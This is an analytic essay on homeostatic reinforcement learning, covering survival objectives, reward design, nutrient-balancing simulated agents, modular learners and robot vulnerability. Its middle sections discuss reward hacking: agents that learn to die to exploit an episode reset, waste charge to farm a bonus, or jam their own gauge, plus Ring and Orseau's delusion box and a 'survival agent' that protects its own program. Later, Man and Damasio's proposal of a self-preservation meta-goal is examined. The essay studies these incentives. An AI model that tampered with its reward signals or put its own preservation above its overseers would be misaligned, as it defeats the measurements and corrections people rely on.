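A designer who wants an agent to survive could make survival the objective. Ashby built machines, called homeostats, that searched at random for settings that would keep their essential variables stable, but random search did not scale to larger problems. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, redefined the goal of such a machine as maximising its probability of surviving over many steps. Like Ashby's definition of survival, this objective needs a viability boundary but no setpoint.

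The drawback is that survival gives a beginner little to learn from. A robot at 5 per cent charge has survived just as well as one at 75 until the moment it stops. A drive function provides an earlier warning, and in principle a designer could choose it so that the warning matches the danger. Suppose the probability of surviving one step in internal state H is

p(H) = e^(−D(H))

The probability of surviving a whole trip is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is minus the sum of the drives. Among trips of the same length, the robot is therefore most likely to survive the one with the lowest total drive.

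For the drive to reflect the foraging robot's chances of survival, the designer would have to measure how dangerous each state is and rescale the drive to match. According to an overview by Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin have argued that the drive function's properties are compatible with survival curves in ecology, but a compatible shape doesn't guarantee the right values. At 40 per cent charge, the robot's drive is 16, which would give it about one chance in nine million of lasting another step. Keramati and Gutkin's link between drive and surprise doesn't supply the missing measurements, because it concerns how common a state is, and a common state can still be dangerous.

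Survival isn't always the final standard for animals either. Keramati and Gutkin concede that, from an evolutionary perspective, physiological stability and survival may only be means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. It would be odd to conclude that such a parent has nothing at stake. So an objective that favours death in some circumstances doesn't by itself show that nothing matters to the agent, though it does mean that a designer can't infer a drive to survive from the agent's regulation of its charge and temperature.

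### What happens when an episode resets

When the simulated robot's battery reaches zero, the program marks that step as the last one, so the learning algorithm counts no value after it. The program then places a robot at a starting position with a full battery and runs the same policy network again. The simulated body has ended, but the learner keeps its network and everything it learned from the failure, so after a thousand such failures it may be very good at finding charging pads.

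The program must not calculate a reward across the reset. Suppose the robot's drive rises from 8 to a fatal 10, and the robot then reappears at its setpoints. If the program treats the reappearance as an ordinary step, the robot gets −2 for dying and then 10 for the fall in drive, which is worth 9 after discounting. Its return is 7, so it will learn to die as a quick way to recharge.

An agent with only one life can't learn in this way. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it is safe, even in an environment that could kill it at any step. Only the agent's own death could be evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. Suppose a robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a road is safe to cross and that each crossing carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying it. If it survives twenty crossings, it should be about 89 per cent confident that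 the road is safe, even if the road is dangerous.

The effect is limited to risks that the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump off a cliff but never does. It learns nothing about the jump, so although it expects to live forever on its present course, it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss the same problem in animals, which can't learn that a body temperature is lethal by trying it. They argue that an inexperienced animal choosing at random is unlikely to go in the same direction many times in a row, so it usually turns back before it gets far. By then it has learned that moving away from the setpoint brings a penalty. In their simulation, an agent started 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials, it was never more than 40 units away. In another run,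 with 100,000 agents and 1,500 trials each, the greatest deviation was 61 units.

This is a useful result about exploration, but the simulation had no viability boundary. The agents stayed within a range because the drive kept rising, and they would have learned the same habits whether the fatal limit was 50 units or 500. With a limit of 50, at least one would have died. The argument also works best when an agent can undo its last step, which a robot at the edge of a ledge can't do.

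Animals don't get resets, although evolution does something slightly similar. Individuals die, and their surviving relatives pass on the inherited tendencies that kept them alive. But what an animal learned during its life is lost when it dies, unless others learned it from that animal. In simulation, a single policy network can learn from the deaths of thousands of bodies, so its skill at avoiding death is poor evidence that death threatened the network itself.

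### Food that shifts the defended level

Even an agent that avoids every fatal accident may regulate its body at the wrong level. Keramati and Gutkin model this with hyperpalatable food, which is food loaded with fat, sugar or salt. They add a term T to the reward for eating it:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

K is the food's effect on the internal state. T is positive for hyperpalatable food and zero for ordinary food, and it doesn't depend on how hungry the animal is.

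Suppose the designer gives the foraging robot an extra reward of 2 for each unit of charge it takes from a particular pad, perhaps to encourage it to use that pad. At 80 per cent charge, another unit would normally give a reward of −1, but the bonus raises this to 1. At 90 per cent, another unit would normally give −3, and the bonus raises this only to −1. The robot therefore stops charging at 90 per cent instead of 80.

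For a squared drive like the robot's, the new level is easy to calculate. The reward for eating is the same as if the setpoint had moved from H* to

H* + T/(2K)

Here T is 2 and K is 1, so the shift is one unit. If the same bonus came with two units of charge, the shift would be half a unit. More nourishing food therefore causes a smaller overshoot for the same extra appeal.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 50 units below their setpoint. Agents given ordinary food settled at the setpoint, while those given hyperpalatable food of equal nutritional content ate more and settled above it. Agents given both foods preferred the hyperpalatable one and also settled above the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin speculate that such a persistent overshoot could lead to obesity.

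The shifted setpoint describes only what happens when the agent eats. If the robot can also choose to waste charge, the bonus gives it an incentive to do so. It can drive in circles until its charge falls from 90 per cent to 80, which earns 1, and then dock again, which also earns 1. Before discounting, the changes in drive cancel over the whole cycle, leaving only the bonus of 2. A far-sighted robot could therefore learn to waste charge so that it can recharge, and this might not show in its average charge.

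The model was meant to explain overeating in people and other animals. People with binge-eating disorder eat compulsively when they aren't hungry, and easy access to hyperpalatable food is a risk factor. Stimulating certain opioid receptors in the brain makes animals eat more high-fat food in particular. Keramati and Gutkin built T to match findings of this kind, so the simulations illustrate their explanation but don't independently support it.

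Animals can also follow a reward that no longer serves their bodies, as they do when they overeat, so such a mismatch doesn't rule out real needs. Excess food changes an animal's tissues regardless of how it tastes, and a real lithium battery ages faster if the robot keeps it nearly full. But in a simulation, holding the charge at 90 per cent does no damage unless the designer has written a rule to make it do so.

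### False readings

The same algebra allows another interpretation of hyperpalatable food, in which the setpoint is unchanged and the animal underestimates its internal state by T/(2K). The robot at 80 per cent charge would then behave at the special pad as if its gauge read 70. An observer who saw only how much it charged there couldn't tell a shifted setpoint from a false reading.

Animals also seem to learn from readings that can be wrong. Rats, for example, ignored milk delivered straight into their stomachs. But these readings don't determine when an animal stops eating or drinking. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals pecked a key for water, some of which went to the mouth and some directly to the stomach. They stopped once they had received enough in total by either route.

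Suppose the foraging robot learns that it can jam its own battery gauge. It has 40 per cent charge, so its drive is 16. Docking at the near pad in the earlier example gives it a return of 14.66. Jamming the gauge at the setpoint of 80 per cent gives it 16 on the next step and zero after that, which is the highest return available from that state, since the drive can't fall below zero. The battery then runs flat and the robot dies, but the gauge still reads 80 per cent, so the recorded drive is zero and the return is the same as if the robot had stayed at the setpoint for ever. The robot has maximised its return as the theory requires, but its drive was calculated from the gauge reading instead of the battery's actual charge.

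In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed this kind of tampering in idealised agents modelled on AIXI. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program and that all its observations pass through. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but an agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1 can program it to always report a reward of 1.

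The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If P is the probability it gives to the box, trying to use it is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), where r is the average reward the agent expects without it. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain.

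Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that their reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information about the world. If the robot jams the gauge itself, however, its policy gets the same false reading as its reward function, so the robot can no longer tell when to recharge. If it alters only the copy sent to the reward function, the policy still gets the correct reading but is no longer rewarded for acting on it.

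Tampering can also make an agent do more to preserve itself. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box will behave just like a survival agent, because it can have the maximum reward for as long as its program remains intact and so only has to protect the program. They establish this only for a special case in which the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to zero, and in which the original agent can still observe its surroundings.

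The homeostatic robot with the jammed gauge has no such reason to protect itself. After the first step, its reward is zero whether or not it survives. A bonus for each step of survival would give it a reason, but it would then need another way to find out its real charge. The robot tampers with the reading in both versions, so whether a deluded agent tries to stay alive depends on the choice of reward scale, which also determines the value of death.

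Ring and Orseau's survival agent also differs from an animal in that its utility depends on its code, not its body. In the foraging robot the code corresponds to the policy, so an empty battery that left the code unchanged would not lower the agent's utility. The survival objective can also keep the agent from learning about its environment. If the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it, the agent will eventually stop taking that action for good. It then won't find out if the action later becomes safe.

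Animals' reward signals are open to similar interference. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain could act as a reward, although it fed the rat nothing. The experimenters placed those electrodes, but people who take drugs alter their own reward signals. As with overeating, a robot's jamming its gauge doesn't show that it lacks needs. Even when the signal no longer tracks the need, a rat that neglects food still needs to eat, and a physical robot with a jammed gauge still needs charge to run.

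An animal's body makes it harder to silence every warning signal at once, because the hormones leptin, insulin and ghrelin carry separate information about fat, carbohydrate and hunger to the brain. Grove and colleagues (2022) also found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate the body better. Signals that arrive after drinking therefore give an animal a chance to correct a misleading taste.

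An engineer could give the robot a comparable check by estimating its charge from several kinds of evidence, such as how far it has driven and when it last docked. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a more general version, in which an agent calculates the value of an outcome from its model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. Such a robot would predict that its battery would run down even if it jammed the gauge, so it would see no benefit in jamming it. This depends on the model being accurate. The paper gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. Similarly, a robot with a working gauge could run out of charge on a drain cover that it mistook for a charging pad.

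## What simulated agents learn from homeostatic reward

Simulated agents trained on homeostatic reward learn to find food, eat what they lack and stop before they have had too much. These behaviors are less impressive the more of them the programmer wrote in. An agent that walks to its food has learned something if nobody rewarded it for walking, but resting when tired may not be learned at all, because the program can stop the agent from acting, as Laurencon and colleagues' program does when fatigue gets too high.

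### From eating to walking

Yoshida's agents, trained to maximise their probability of survival, learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable. In some environments they learned this from visual input. A single reward formula covered all of this, with no separate reward for food or penalty for poison, so the agents had to learn which was which from the effects on their internal state. The program fixed those effects, and the agents chose from a set of ready-made actions, so they didn't have to learn to control a body.

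Earlier studies of homeostatic reinforcement learning had covered only small problems, so in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (2023), Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi set out to extend the method to rich sensory input and continuous motor control. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Yoshida, Tatsuya Daikoku, Yukie Nagai and Yasuo Kuniyoshi trained policies that took in several kinds of readings at once, including images, and produced continuous motor commands. The agents couldn't reach food by standing still, so they learned to move their whole bodies. In their 2025 overview, Yoshida and colleagues call this movement a side effect of controlling internal states.

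In the forerunner of that study, a 2021 comparison of reward definitions, Yoshida and colleagues explained that such a simple reward can produce complicated behaviour because the complexity of the reward is "outsourced" to the body and its environment. The designer still has to build a world in which the agent must walk to get food, but doesn't have to write a reward for walking.

Behaviour that looks like self-regulation can come from an agent's design instead of from reward. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (2024) describes an agent that keeps its temperature steady by moving to suitable places, much as a desert lizard basks and then retreats to the shade. Its designers gave it a neural mass model, a set of equations for the average activity of groups of neurons, that reproduces the lizard's self-regulation. An observer couldn't tell from the basking alone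 whether the agent had learned it.

### Balancing two nutrients

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) put a four-legged agent with eight motorised joints into a walled enclosure with ten red food balls and ten blue ones. The agent has a red and a blue nutrient level, each with a setpoint of 0. Both levels fall by 0.00015 at every step, and eating a ball raises the matching level by 0.1. At twenty steps a second, the agent uses up one ball's worth of each nutrient about every 33 seconds. The episode ends if either level goes below −1 or above 1, so the agent can die of overeating as well as starvation. If it starts at its setpoints and eats nothing, it lasts about five and a half minutes.

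The reward for nutrition is 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the setpoints. Suppose the agent's red level is −0.5 and its blue level is 0. Eating a red ball gives a reward of 9, and eating a blue ball gives −1. As the agent eats red balls, the reward for eating another drops. Its blue level is also falling, so blue balls eventually become the better choice. The agent gets no reward for walking, turning towards food or switching between colours.

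To make training easier, the designers added small penalties for tilting the torso and using strong torques, so the agent's upright posture was partly due to these penalties. They also gave it a separate set of distance sensors for each colour, so it never had to learn to recognise food. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that tries out the current policy, then shifts it a limited amount towards the actions that turned out better than expected. Training took about 150 million steps, or 87 days of simulated time.

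The study was meant to compare the trained agents with real animals on an unbalanced diet. An animal that needs 10 units each of the red and blue nutrients can't meet both needs exactly if its only food contains 3 units of red for every unit of blue. Nutritional biologists have described several ways that different species compromise.

| Rule of compromise | Portions eaten | Red | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
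| Closest distance: get as near as possible to the target for both | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: let the excess of red match the shortage of blue | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: eat enough blue, however much red comes with it | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues had already produced all of these patterns with PPO agents in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (2023), and the 2024 study did so in more detail. The researchers kept the reward function the same each time and changed the agent's metabolism. With the metabolism described above, agents approximately followed the closest-distance rule. To get the equal-distance pattern, the researchers added a rule that converts an excess of one nutrient into the other, so that an agent with 0.3 too much blue and 0.2 too little red ends up with 0.1 too much blue and the right amount of red. To get the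 no-interaction pattern, they held the red level constant whatever the agent ate.

Arikawa and colleagues describe the strategies as emergent, but the agent's design determined some of them more than others. An agent whose red level never changes gets no penalty for eating too much red, so the designers had more or less built the no-interaction result into its body. The closest-distance result is stronger because it came from the simplest metabolism. In all three cases, the agent still had to learn to carry out the strategy with eight joints.

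The tests also exposed a weakness in the closest-distance agents. The researchers froze the trained policies and gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients, regardless of its colour. They ran 20 sessions of 8,000 steps for each mixture and averaged the results over the agents that survived, which leaves out the worst failures. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, the closest-distance agents ate more red than the rule predicts. Yoshida and colleagues think this happened because agents short of blue kept going to the blue balls, which had restored their blue level throughout training but now contained mainly red.

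Insects can learn within hours which smells or colours go with a nutrient they need. A frozen policy can't, but Yoshida and colleagues suggest that further training in the new conditions might model this relearning. Arikawa and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about strategies. Solitary insects follow the closest-distance rule and gregarious ones the equal-distance rule, so an animal may change its strategy with its circumstances, but each agent in their study had one fixed set of metabolic rules.

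In a further experiment, the 2024 study kept the ordinary metabolism but gave blue more weight in the drive function, in ratios from 1:1 up to 16:1. As the ratio rose, the agents moved from closest distance towards no interaction. A designer can therefore get much the same diet by changing either the body or the reward. The researchers see this as an advantage for engineers, who could choose a household robot's long-term habits by adjusting the weights. For the same reason, an observer can't infer from the diet alone what the agent's body needs.

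### One learner or one for each need

All of these agents add their needs together into one reward. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) instead divided the agent into subagents that each learned to satisfy a single need and competed over what the agent did next. They compared this modular agent with a standard "monolithic" agent that had one learner for everything. Both kinds used deep reinforcement learning to keep a set of physiological variables stable in a variety of simulated environments, and the modular agents were much better at satisfying their needs overall. The same group had argued for this design in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022).

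The foraging robot could work this way. One learner would estimate the value of each action for charge and another its value for cooling, and the robot would take the action with the highest total. Suppose the estimates are as follows:

| Destination | Value for charge | Value for cooling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near pad, in the sun | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Shade without a pad | −1 | 3 | 2 |
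| Far pad, in the shade | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The charge learner would pick the near pad and the cooling learner the plain shade, but the robot goes to the shaded pad. If the near pad is then moved, only the charge learner has much to relearn, which may be one reason modular agents cope well with change. Competition between learners may also help these agents explore. As the more urgent problem alternates between the robot's battery and its motors, different learners have the most influence, and the robot visits places it would otherwise have ignored.

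Separate learners also have drawbacks. They reproduce the combined reward exactly if the drive is a sum with one term for each need, as in the nutrition study. The robot's drive function takes a root of the sum, which makes a recharge worth less when the motors are hot, but a learner whose only input is charge would value the recharge the same at any motor temperature. Each learner may also overvalue a plan that the other will interrupt.

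The experiments support a claim about efficient learning. Yoshida and colleagues' overview mentions that this work also connects the subagents with the idea of multiple selves in theories of consciousness, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. Because the subagents share one body, they all stop if the robot's battery runs out, however well the cooling learner has done its job.

### Acting before the need arises

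The agent that learned to warm itself before an expected ethanol injection moved away from its setpoint to be closer to it later. This can reduce the total squared deviation. Suppose the foraging robot is about to climb a ramp that will heat its motors by 3 units for one step. If the motors start at their setpoint, the squared deviation on the ramp is 9. If the robot first stands in the shade until the motors are 1 unit too cool, the squared deviation is 1 before the climb and 4 during it, for a total of 5.

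If the drive were simply the distance from the setpoint, the total would be 3 either way, and the robot would have no reason to prepare unless the heat lasted for several steps. So whether an agent acts early depends on the shape of the drive function and how long a disturbance lasts, as well as on the agent's ability to predict. The preprint *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* accepts that such models account for anticipation but criticises them for lacking a mechanism for gradual change from trial to trial. The rats in the ethanol experiment, for example, took days to adjust.

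Agents can also prepare for shortages. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes an agent with several internal variables that decay over time and can be replenished from resources scattered around its environment. The objective penalised both the variables' deviations from their set points and the effort of moving. When resources were sparse, the agent stocked up. The objective did not directly reward stocking up, though the penalty on movement discouraged long trips. The policies came from optimal control methods in simple one-dimensional environments and from evolutionary algorithms in two-dimensional ones. This kind of foresight therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning. It comes from the objective and the environment, and any good enough optimiser may find it.

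### Food that moves

The frozen policies in the nutrition study went wrong because the food had changed. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest that an agent that has to stay alive under changing conditions could develop a world model (an internal representation of how its surroundings behave) without being trained to make predictions. It might also come to explore actively, because an agent that doesn't look for new food will run out when the old supply fails. They proposed a hypothetical architecture for such an agent but did not report an experiment. The preprint *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* makes the related claim that bodily information and motivation alone can lead an agent to keep acquiring new skills.

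Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested a small part of this idea. At each step the agent either pulls one of three levers or rests. One lever has food behind it and delivers a portion 90 per cent of the time, while the others deliver nothing. The food has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. The agent's energy has a setpoint of 0, falls by 0.05 a step and rises by 0.12 with each portion. The agent dies if its energy reaches −1 or 1.

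Starting from the setpoint, an agent that doesn't eat starves in 20 steps, and one that pulls the right lever every time dies of overeating after about 17. An agent that pulls levers at random gains an average of 0.036 units a step, which is less than it uses. To last the full 2,000 steps, an agent has to find the food, rest when it has had enough, and start looking again each time the food moves, which happens about twenty times.

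Yoshida trained the agents with PPO and gave them a recurrent network, which can retain recent events because its activity carries over from one step to the next. One version received its energy reading and its own last action. A comparison version received only the energy reading, and survived for long only when the food happened to stay behind one lever. A rise of 0.07 in energy indicates that the agent has just eaten, but locating the food also requires information about which lever it pulled.

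Averaged over 20 runs, the agents that were given their last action as an input outperformed those that weren't. They did better with the last four energy readings than with only the latest one, probably because detecting a change takes two readings. A conventional agent that was given its last reward directly learned more efficiently than either, and quickly reached the 2,000-step limit. Yoshida held the networks' weights fixed during the tests, so the agents adapted to the food's movements through changes in network activity. Training had produced networks that could adapt in this way, which is what meta-learning means here.

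The designer did not reward the agents for trying another lever, but did give them memory and a record of their past actions. The designer also added a small penalty for every action except resting, to make the behaviour easier to see in the graphs.

It is less clear that these agents have a world model. An agent could also survive by following a much simpler rule, which is to stay with a lever that has just given food and move to the next one after a failure. While the food stays in one place, an agent that follows this rule and never rests eats on about nine steps out of twelve. It gains 0.09 units of energy a step, well above the 0.05 it uses, and it can rest whenever its energy gets too high. The trained network may represent more than this rule, but survival times alone can't show that it does. In contrast, *Awareness of being*, a computational model of mindfulness and mind-wandering,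 explicitly trains an agent to form a predictive model of its own position, its energy and a cue that reveals where the food is.

In the lever experiment, the energy level determines the reward and is one of the network's inputs, but the learning algorithm works the same way whether the agent is starving or well fed. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a conceptual paper, proposes letting estimates of the agent's internal state also control how it learns.

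### Good regulation and real need

These agents competently keep the variables their designers chose within limits, often by acting before a deficit appears. They also turn back from their viability boundaries, much as Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires. If regulating well were enough to give an agent something at stake, the quadruped would qualify.

But suppose a programmer relabels the quadruped's nutrient levels as the stocks of two products in a distant shop. Each ball is now a delivery, and the episode ends when the shop runs out of a product or has no room left. Every number in the program is the same, so PPO learns the same policy and the agent performs equally well. Its performance therefore can't show whether it is regulating its own nutrient levels or somebody else's stock.

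Poor self-regulation doesn't settle whether an agent has something at stake either. A newborn kitten regulates itself far worse than the simulated quadruped does. It needs its mother for warmth and food, and it will die if nobody provides them.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a study of agents that can sense each other's internal states, argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary because the agent's viability depends on them. That is true of an animal's blood sugar, but the researchers in the nutrition study describe its two nutrients as entirely hypothetical, and the nutrients affect the quadruped's survival only through a rule that ends the episode at −1 or 1. Until then, a shortage has no effect on the body. At −0.99 the quadruped's motors are as strong and its sensors reach as far as they did at 0, whereas an animal that close to starving could hardly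 stand.

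## Controllers that their own body can damage

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* calls an agent vulnerable if a worsening internal state reduces its ability to correct that state, as when hunger weakens an animal and makes it worse at finding food. The simulated quadruped was not vulnerable in this sense.

### Two robots on a hot day

The foraging robot could be built in two versions. On a hot day, the sun and the motors together add 2 °C a minute, and a policy running at full speed can remove 3 °C a minute by choosing shade, gentler routes and rests. In the first version, overheating only lowers the reward, so motors that are 6 °C above the setpoint return to it in six minutes.

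In the second robot, the computer shares a casing with the motors and slows down as the casing heats up. The policy then makes fewer decisions a second, so the robot drives past patches of shade before it can turn. Suppose each degree above the setpoint costs it 0.2 °C a minute of cooling. If the motors are x degrees too hot, a minute later they will be too hot by

x + 2 − (3 − 0.2x) = 1.2x − 1

If the robot is 5 degrees above its setpoint, its temperature stays there. From 4 degrees above, it returns to the setpoint in about nine minutes. From 6 degrees above, it keeps getting hotter, reaching 7.5 degrees after five minutes and 11.2 after ten. The robot therefore cannot recover once it is more than 5 degrees too hot, which is well below the temperature at which its motor insulation fails.

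This changes which policy is best, even if both robots have the same drive function. The second robot should head for shade at 3 or 4 degrees, when the first could still safely finish what it was doing. The reward doesn't need a steeper penalty, because learning will account for the way small deviations lead to large ones.

Vulnerability doesn't depend on reward. If an engineer freezes both policies and deletes the reward function, overheating no longer affects the first robot until something breaks, but it still slows the second. A rule that ends the episode takes effect only at the viability boundary, when no agent is left to do better or worse, whereas vulnerability affects the agent before it reaches that boundary.

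The second robot still isn't precarious, because its circuits don't need the robot's activity to keep existing. If someone switches it off and leaves it in the shade, the processor cools down and later works as well as before. When a bacterium starves, by contrast, its machinery breaks down.

### What a simulated body can damage

The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling* move around a two-dimensional field and collect food. Their energy has a setpoint of 0 and falls by 0.001 at every step. An agent counts as damaged and can't move if its energy falls below −0.7, and the episode ends if it falls below −1. An agent that starts at its setpoint and eats nothing can therefore move for about 700 steps, after which only a partner can save it, by bringing food within about 300 steps.

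Here the damage affects the body but not the controller. An agent's network computes in exactly the same way at −0.9 as at 0, but its commands to move have no effect. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) lists ways a simulation could make the agent's internal state affect the controller too. That state could alter the network's connections, its learning rule, the accuracy of its predictions or the size of its memory for past experience. Some changes would be irreversible, so an agent that let its internal state deteriorate too far would permanently lose part of its capacity to act or learn.

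This sort of change is permanent only if the programmer never restores an undamaged copy of the network. If the program reloads one at the start of each episode, along with a new body, the damage lasts only until the episode ends.

### Man and Damasio's proposal

The idea of deliberately making robots vulnerable owes much to Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They start from the common view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A robot that collects litter, for example, pursues its owner's goals. Man and Damasio think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a "meta-goal" of its own, self-preservation, as living organisms do. With this meta-goal, the robot would presumably still collect litter, but would stop when it needed to get out of the sun.

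Man and Damasio hold that an organism with a mind experiences the condition of its living body as feelings, and that these feelings do much to regulate what it does. They infer that a machine with something like homeostasis might, under certain conditions, acquire a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, similar to feeling.

A machine has to sense its condition before it can evaluate it, and soft materials are attractive because they can help with this. A steel shell may show no sign of trouble until it cracks, but a soft skin stretches and tears gradually, and sensors inside it can detect this. Man and Damasio cite work on an electronic skin that detects and locates damage at several sites. They would combine such materials with multisensory abstraction, in which a network forms representations that draw on several senses. The sight of a thorn bush might then produce some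 of the same internal activity as a puncture.

In a passage that Nerdist quotes, Man and Damasio say they start by "introducing vulnerability". They contrast this with the usual ways of making a robot resilient, which are thicker armour and more processing power.

The proposal contains an engineering claim and a claim about feeling. The engineering claim is that such machines would work better across a range of environments, which engineers can test by building some. A fair test has to separate the effect of vulnerability from the effect of sensing, because a damage-sensing skin would give an armoured robot the same early warnings as a vulnerable one. Engineers would therefore have to give two robots identical sensors and let damage impair the controller in only one of them.

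The claim about feeling is that the machines would exhibit "equivalents to feeling". If this means an internal signal that tracks the body's state and guides behaviour, both foraging robots already have one in their temperature readings, and vulnerability adds nothing to it. If it means that the hot robot feels hot, better performance isn't evidence for it, and the argument rests on an analogy with organisms. The 2019 paper is cautious about this, but Damasio later put it more strongly in an interview, Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*. He said that robots would need a bit of vulnerability to be conscious, and that a computer able to regulate itself and sense deviations would be on the way to having feelings.

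### A network that changes its own learning rate

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a version of the engineering claim on a network with no body. The network classifies images, either handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST or articles of clothing from a similar one called Fashion-MNIST. It learns from labelled examples, so this is supervised learning and not reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of such training, the algorithm changes each connection in the network by

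change = −(learning rate) × (slope of the error)

The slope is how fast the error would rise if the connection became stronger. The programmer normally picks the learning rate. If it is too low, the network corrects its mistakes slowly, and if it is too high, each new example overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones.

In the homeostatic network, the digits affect the learning rate. Some excite the network that classifies them and others inhibit it. A network that classifies badly could therefore end up with a learning rate that makes it hard to improve. This makes the network vulnerable, although the damage is to its learning and not to its movements.

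The experimenters tested the network under concept shift, where the relationship between images and labels changes during training. For example, threes and sevens might trade labels, so the network has to unlearn the old answers. The number of swaps ranged from 0 to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training data). If an epoch covers all 60,000 MNIST training images, 500 swaps amount to one every 120 images.

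The experiments used two kinds of control, one with a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate varied at random. The random control is important because a varying rate could help just by happening to be high right after a swap. The experiments used 20 replicates, so the comparison doesn't depend on one lucky network.

The homeostatic networks adapted better to concept shift, and their advantage was greatest at the highest rates of shift. They also coped well when the rate of shift changed. But there were also drawbacks, and *Need is All You Need* claims only, in the abstract listed for NeurIPS, that vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

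A rough calculation suggests why frequent label swaps would matter. Suppose each example removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the learning rate. After 120 examples, a learner with a rate of 0.01 still has 30 per cent of the error left, while one with a rate of 0.05 has about 0.2 per cent. If the labels are swapped every 120 images, the slow learner never catches up. If they never change, both learners eventually learn them, and an odd example disrupts the slow one less.

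On this calculation, though, any learner with a high enough rate would do well, whether or not it was vulnerable. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the size of its own updates. The experiments therefore show that this form of self-regulation can beat a constant rate and a random one, but not whether it beats the methods engineers already use to adapt a network's updates.

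Man and colleagues argue that accurate recognition is desirable to the agent itself because it guides decisions about turning its own functions up or down. But in their published pseudocode, an image's effect on the network depends on the label the network predicts, not the true label. Suppose threes raise the learning rate and eights lower it. If the network mistakes an eight for a three, its learning rate goes up, just as it would for a real three.

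Under the rule as printed, the network's guess determines the effect on the network even when the guess is wrong, so only the ordinary error signal that every classifier gets penalizes it for mistaking one digit for another. By contrast, a poisonous mushroom harms someone who takes it for an edible one. A closer model of need would let the true digit set the effect and let the network use its guess to accept or refuse the image.

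### Internal state as a control signal

A controller can depend on the state of its body without being vulnerable. Diego Candia-Rivera's *Interoceptive machine framework* is a design for agents whose internal variables affect their rewards, their choices and their exploration. It gives each variable a preferred range instead of a setpoint, which brings it closer to Ashby's essential variables, and subtracts a cost when a variable strays:

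reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The number λ sets how much weight internal stability gets relative to the task. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent task success from outweighing severe internal instability, but the formula alone can't guarantee that. If a piece of litter is worth 10 points and the homeostatic penalty for fetching it is 4, then with λ at 2 the robot still gains 2 points. The framework needs a separate rule that puts safety first near the boundary, and Candia-Rivera proposes an arbitration layer to do this.

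More distinctively, the agent's internal state also affects how randomly it chooses actions. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. (It is unrelated to the motors' temperature.) If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when τ is 1, over 99 per cent when τ is 0.2 and 55 per cent when τ is 5. The designer makes τ depend on the internal state, so a robot with a low battery could become more cautious and stick to the pad it knows, or more adventurous and look for a new one.

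One further module, which Candia-Rivera likens to a gut feeling, adds up the predicted threats to the agent's internal variables and makes the policy more careful before anything has gone wrong. Another rewards exploration that teaches the agent about its own internal dynamics as well as its surroundings. For instance, the robot might learn how fast its motors heat up on gravel. The agent prioritizes stability when its variables are near their limits and exploration when they are safe.

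As the robot's battery runs down, its controller changes in ways the designer chose because they should make recovery more likely. In the robot with the slow processor, the change makes recovery less likely. An engineer who only wanted reliable machines would want as much of the helpful kind of dependence as possible and as little of the harmful kind.

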